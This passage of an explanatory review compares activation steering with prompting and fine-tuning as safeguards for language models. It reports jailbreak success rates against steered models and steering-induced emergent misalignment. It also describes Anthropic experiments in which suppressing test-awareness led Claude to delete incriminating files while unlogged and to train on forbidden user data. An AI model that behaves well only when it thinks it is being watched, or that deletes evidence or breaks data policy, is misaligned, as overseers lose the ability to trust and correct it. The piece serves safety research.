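Low settings also worked well against one kind of attack, which adds a string of computed characters to a harmful request so that the model starts its answer with "Sure". Clamping two refusal features at 4 in Phi-3 Mini cut the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, again with little loss of accuracy. However, the researchers had computed those strings against the unsteered model. In another attack, PAIR, a model rewrites its prompt after seeing how the steered model responds. Clamping the main feature at 4 only lowered PAIR's success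 rate from 91.4% to 86.9%. Lowering it to 10% required clamping the feature at 12, the setting that ruined the model's mathematics. The two tests clamped different sets of features, but they suggest that mild steering works best against attackers who don't adapt to it.

### Side effects on behaviour nobody meant to change

Accuracy tests wouldn't reveal every side effect. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, a problem known as *emergent misalignment*. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that steering can also cause this problem.

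In one study's main experiments, researchers steered Qwen3.5-27B along a direction derived from the narrow task of writing insecure code, then sent it harmful requests from two benchmarks covering 16 categories, including malware, disinformation and financial advice. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories, while the unsteered model gave almost none. Directions derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects, as did steering in other model families, though the severity varied a lot.

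Steering also produced harmful answers at a higher overall rate than fine-tuning on the same insecure code. The steered answers contained less stray code, which would make them more useful to someone with bad intentions. The difference in rates probably depends on the layers and strength chosen. As the strength increased, the rate of coherent harmful answers rose, then fell as the text broke down.

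The directions came from deliberately harmful tasks and the test prompts asked for harm, so the result doesn't show that a politeness vector would make a model malicious. Two earlier studies that Cao and colleagues describe matter more for ordinary use. In one, random directions and SAE features weakened refusal. In the other, vectors built for harmless purposes, such as making a model answer in JSON, made jailbreaks succeed more often. A developer who adds any vector would therefore have to rerun all the safety tests, including those unrelated to the vector's purpose.

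### Steering only when the prompt looks harmful

Lee and colleagues found that constantly steering a model towards refusal could damage its general performance. In 2024 they proposed one remedy, *conditional steering*, in which a detector checks each prompt and the system steers the model only if the detector flags the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this on Phi-3 Mini, using a separate model with 7 billion parameters as the detector and clamping the feature at 12:

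| When they steered | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Always | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| When flagged | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

Conditional steering kept nearly three quarters of the gain in safety and removed almost all of the side effects. It raised the log odds by about 1.5 for harmful prompts and 0.4 for harmless ones, so its effect was stronger on harmful prompts, as intended.

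But all of that selectivity comes from the detector. If a jailbreak gets past it, the attacker faces the unsteered model, so a prompt can still defeat the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers are vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their classifier came from the creators of WildGuard, so it probably works better on WildGuard prompts than on unfamiliar attacks.

O'Brien and colleagues don't compare conditional steering with the obvious alternative of refusing every flagged prompt. Refusing would have stopped at least as many harmful prompts, and it needs no SAE. Steering could do better only on harmless prompts that the classifier flags by mistake, since the steered model might still answer some of them. They suggest steering on prompts where the classifier is uncertain, which seems more promising than steering on every flagged prompt.

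A simpler approach would be to use the refusal feature as its own detector. The researchers tried this by multiplying the feature's existing strength instead of clamping it. This would work only if the feature stayed near zero on harmless text, but it is evidently active there at a low level, and multiplication amplifies that too. Multiplying by 100 raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 21.6% to 32.8% without increasing refusals of harmful ones. Multiplying by 500 reduced the MMLU score to 1.8%.

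The methods from Herbster and colleagues that steer only tokens on the wrong side of a boundary had a milder form of the same weakness.

### Letting the unsteered model reject the steering

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, check the effect of steering as the model writes. Their method, DIRECTER, makes the model give more weight to the instructions already in the prompt, rather than pushing it towards a concept. It does this by scaling some of the attention keys for the instruction tokens.

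At each step, DIRECTER computes the next-token probabilities without steering. If another token comes close enough to the most probable one, it computes the probabilities again with steering. It accepts the steered choice only if the unsteered model also finds that token plausible:

p(steered choice) ≥ β · p(unsteered favourite)

Both probabilities come from the unsteered model, and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the steered choice fails, the method halves the number of steered layers and tries again. If nothing passes, it uses the unsteered prediction.

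DIRECTER worked well for boosting instructions. On a test of mathematics problems with formatting rules, it got the format right 99.1% of the time and the answer right 86.9% of the time. PASTA, an older method for the same purpose, got the format right 99.2% of the time but the answer only 48.1% of the time. DIRECTER made text generation about 16% slower than it was without steering.

The same rule would be a poor safeguard against jailbreaks. Suppose β is 0.1, and a jailbreak has made the model 90% likely to begin its answer with "Sure" and 2% likely to begin with "Sorry". If steering favours "Sorry", the method rejects it, because 2% is less than a tenth of 90%. The check therefore cancels steering when it conflicts most strongly with the prompt. That suits DIRECTER, which Kang and Kim designed to reinforce the prompt, but a developer who added such a check to a safety vector would lose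 much of the reason for steering.

### Steering fewer tokens

Bao and colleagues call their method PrOSV, for prompt-only steering vector. They recommend editing only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. An ordinary vector, built to act on every token, isn't a direct substitute, because the best direction for editing only those four tokens is different.

PrOSV did much less damage than steering every token, but still more than a prompt asking for the same concept. These are the scores for the preference-trained vectors on shortened versions of MMLU and the school mathematics test:

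| Method | Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 93.0% | 74.0% |
| Prompt asking for the concept | 62.1% | 88.6% | 63.8% |
| PrOSV | 56.2% | 66.8% | 59.2% |
| Steering every token | 41.3% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

Even the prompt lowered the scores, since working an unrelated concept into an exam answer gets in the way of answering. These vectors add concepts, so a vector that keeps a model from doing something harmful might lower scores by a larger or smaller amount.

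PrOSV was competitive with prompting at getting a concept into the text. On AxBench, it scored higher than prompting for Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.060) and Gemma-2-2B, but lower for Gemma-2-9B. It also added 37 times less computation than steering every token.

As a safeguard, PrOSV has a drawback in that it resists contrary instructions less well than full-strength steering of every token. Conditional steering and DIRECTER have a similar drawback, because each protects harmless prompts by letting the text have some influence on the outcome.

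### How developers use steering now

Anthropic has published a use of steering that avoids most of these problems because it steers the model during testing, not in the product. Models have become good at recognising tests, and a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that recognising tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

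Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers left the test prompts unchanged, including all the signs that a scenario was staged, and steered against the model's internal representation of being tested. This is suppression against contrary context. They tried 14 directions. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for paired sentences, such as one calling the scenario fictional and one calling it real. They applied the steering to every token.

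| Test | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Older Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the first test, steering with each of the 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window when nobody was logging its actions. It refused without steering, but when steered it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered answer hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that an internal representation of being tested can affect the model's behavior even when the model writes nothing about it.

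As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features with the same strength. Mentions of a test fell by less, and the model took no misaligned actions. So steering at that strength wasn't enough by itself to cause the misbehaviour.

The 8–9% figure still needs careful interpretation. It comes from the most effective of the 14 directions, and most of the others gave between 0% and 5%. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the text. They couldn't rule out that some directions also carry information about ethics, in which case steering against them would directly weaken good behaviour. In the file-deletion example, the model didn't reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Steering may have damaged its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that Claude's good behaviour depended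 partly, but not entirely, on recognising tests.

Longer simulated conversations gave similar results. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, Claude trained a model on user data marked "do not use", while saying that this broke the company's policy. The strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features, though the steered model scored no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

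Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 with somewhat different directions and tests. This time it fixed the steering strength at a quarter of the average activation length, roughly the most it could use without causing strange outputs. Misaligned behaviour rose only modestly in the simulated conversations. Random features had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the increase came simply from disturbing the model. In a blackmail test, misaligned actions rose slightly under some of the chosen directions but not under random ones. Two other tests of harmful actions showed no change.

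The researchers also looked for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. They suppressed the model's representations of being tested and of refusal while it answered biology questions. If the model had been holding back for either reason, its score should have risen, but the score didn't change significantly. That is reassuring, but the result would be the same if the suppressed directions had failed to capture whatever made the model hold back.

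Nobody knows how a commercial model would have behaved if it had believed a test was real use, so researchers can't check whether steering reveals that behavior correctly. To get around this, *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently during evaluations, so that researchers know in advance what steering should uncover.

The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

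Steering suits this job better than it suits protecting a deployed product. No attacker is trying to defeat it, and a drop in mathematics scores matters little if no customer uses the steered model. A deployed safeguard has to work on the first attempt, but researchers can discard garbled outputs and compare the rest with outputs from random steering.

### Who can apply it, and who can undo it

The three ways of controlling a model also differ in practical respects that the test scores don't capture:

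| | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply it | Anyone who can write to the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever can train the weights |
| Who can undo it | Often a user, with more text | Whoever runs the model | Whoever can train or edit the weights |
| How to audit it | Read the prompt, then test | Inspect the direction and strength, then test | Compare the models' behaviour |
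| Cost before use | Writing and testing | Finding and testing a direction | A training run |
| Cost per answer | Extra tokens to process | Usually small, plus any detector | Usually none |

Steering has its clearest advantage when a company keeps the model on its own servers. Users can't switch the steering off, and the company can change or withdraw it within minutes. If anyone can download the model, this advantage disappears, because they can run it without the steering step. People can also train away fine-tuned safeguards in a downloaded model, and Arditi and colleagues showed that steering itself can weaken trained refusal.

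Auditing is harder than it looks in the table, because all three methods need behavioural tests. With steering, an auditor can check exactly which direction a company uses and how strongly, but can't do the same for the many small weight changes made by fine-tuning. Even so, a direction's label doesn't tell the auditor everything the direction does. O'Brien and colleagues identified a refusal feature but couldn't explain why steering with it led to wrong answers in mathematics. A written rule is easier to understand, but an auditor can't tell from reading it whether the model will obey.

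The computation needed depends on the kind of steering. Adding a fixed vector takes very little. Training the SAE for Phi-3 Mini took about a week on one high-end graphics processor, but the company could then reuse it for many features. Conditional steering can take much more computation, because a detector has to process every prompt. The detector O'Brien and colleagues used was larger than the model it protected.

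Developers can also combine steering with fine-tuning. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced *preventative steering*. Engineers who expect their training data to make a model more sycophantic steer it *towards* sycophancy during fine-tuning, then switch the steering off. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that fitting the training data requires five units of sycophancy. Without steering, all five must come from changes to the weights. If steering already supplies them, training needs to change the weights very little in that direction, so most of the sycophancy disappears when the steering is removed.

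Chen, Arditi and colleagues reported that steering during training limited unwanted personality changes and damaged general ability less than steering against the unwanted trait after training. The trained model runs without steering, so the method adds no computation to each answer. It protects the model from its training data, but it leaves no steering in place to counter a hostile prompt. If a user asks for flattery, any resistance has to come from the model's weights.

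### The case for and against relying on it

Bao and colleagues describe steering vectors as easier to interpret and reverse than fine-tuning, and as more efficient and robust than prompting. They argue that the vectors can become a practical engineering tool if engineers don't have to tune the strength for each concept and if steering does little harm to the model's other abilities. PrOSV meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. The RePS vectors also support the claim about robustness, because they kept more of their effect than system prompts did when users told the model to ignore its rules.

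O'Brien and colleagues see promise in changing a model's behaviour quickly, without retraining it, but conclude that researchers need to understand and reduce the loss of ability SAE steering causes before anyone deploys it. Cao and colleagues go further and reject the assumption that being able to say what each vector is for makes steering safer than fine-tuning. Their experiments support this, since a direction taken from one narrow task changed how the model answered requests about many others. McKenzie and colleagues add that a model which corrects itself under steering might also resist steering used as a safeguard.

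Much of this disagreement is about whether the damage comes from badly chosen directions or from strong pushes in general. If the directions are the problem, better methods should remove most of the damage. Wang and colleagues' results on Gemma-2-9B support this view, since a plain difference in means stopped many more jailbreaks with almost no loss in mathematics performance, though they didn't report refusals of harmless requests. The results for the philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini and the random features in Claude Opus 4.5 suggest the opposite, since steering with them did harm even though they had nothing to do with safety.

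These studies used different models, attacks and steering strengths, so their results can't show whether steering resists attacks better than a system prompt or fine-tuning. A fair test would adjust a system prompt, a fine-tuned rule and a steering vector until the model refused the same share of harmless requests with each, and then have attackers who know which safeguard is in place try to get around it.
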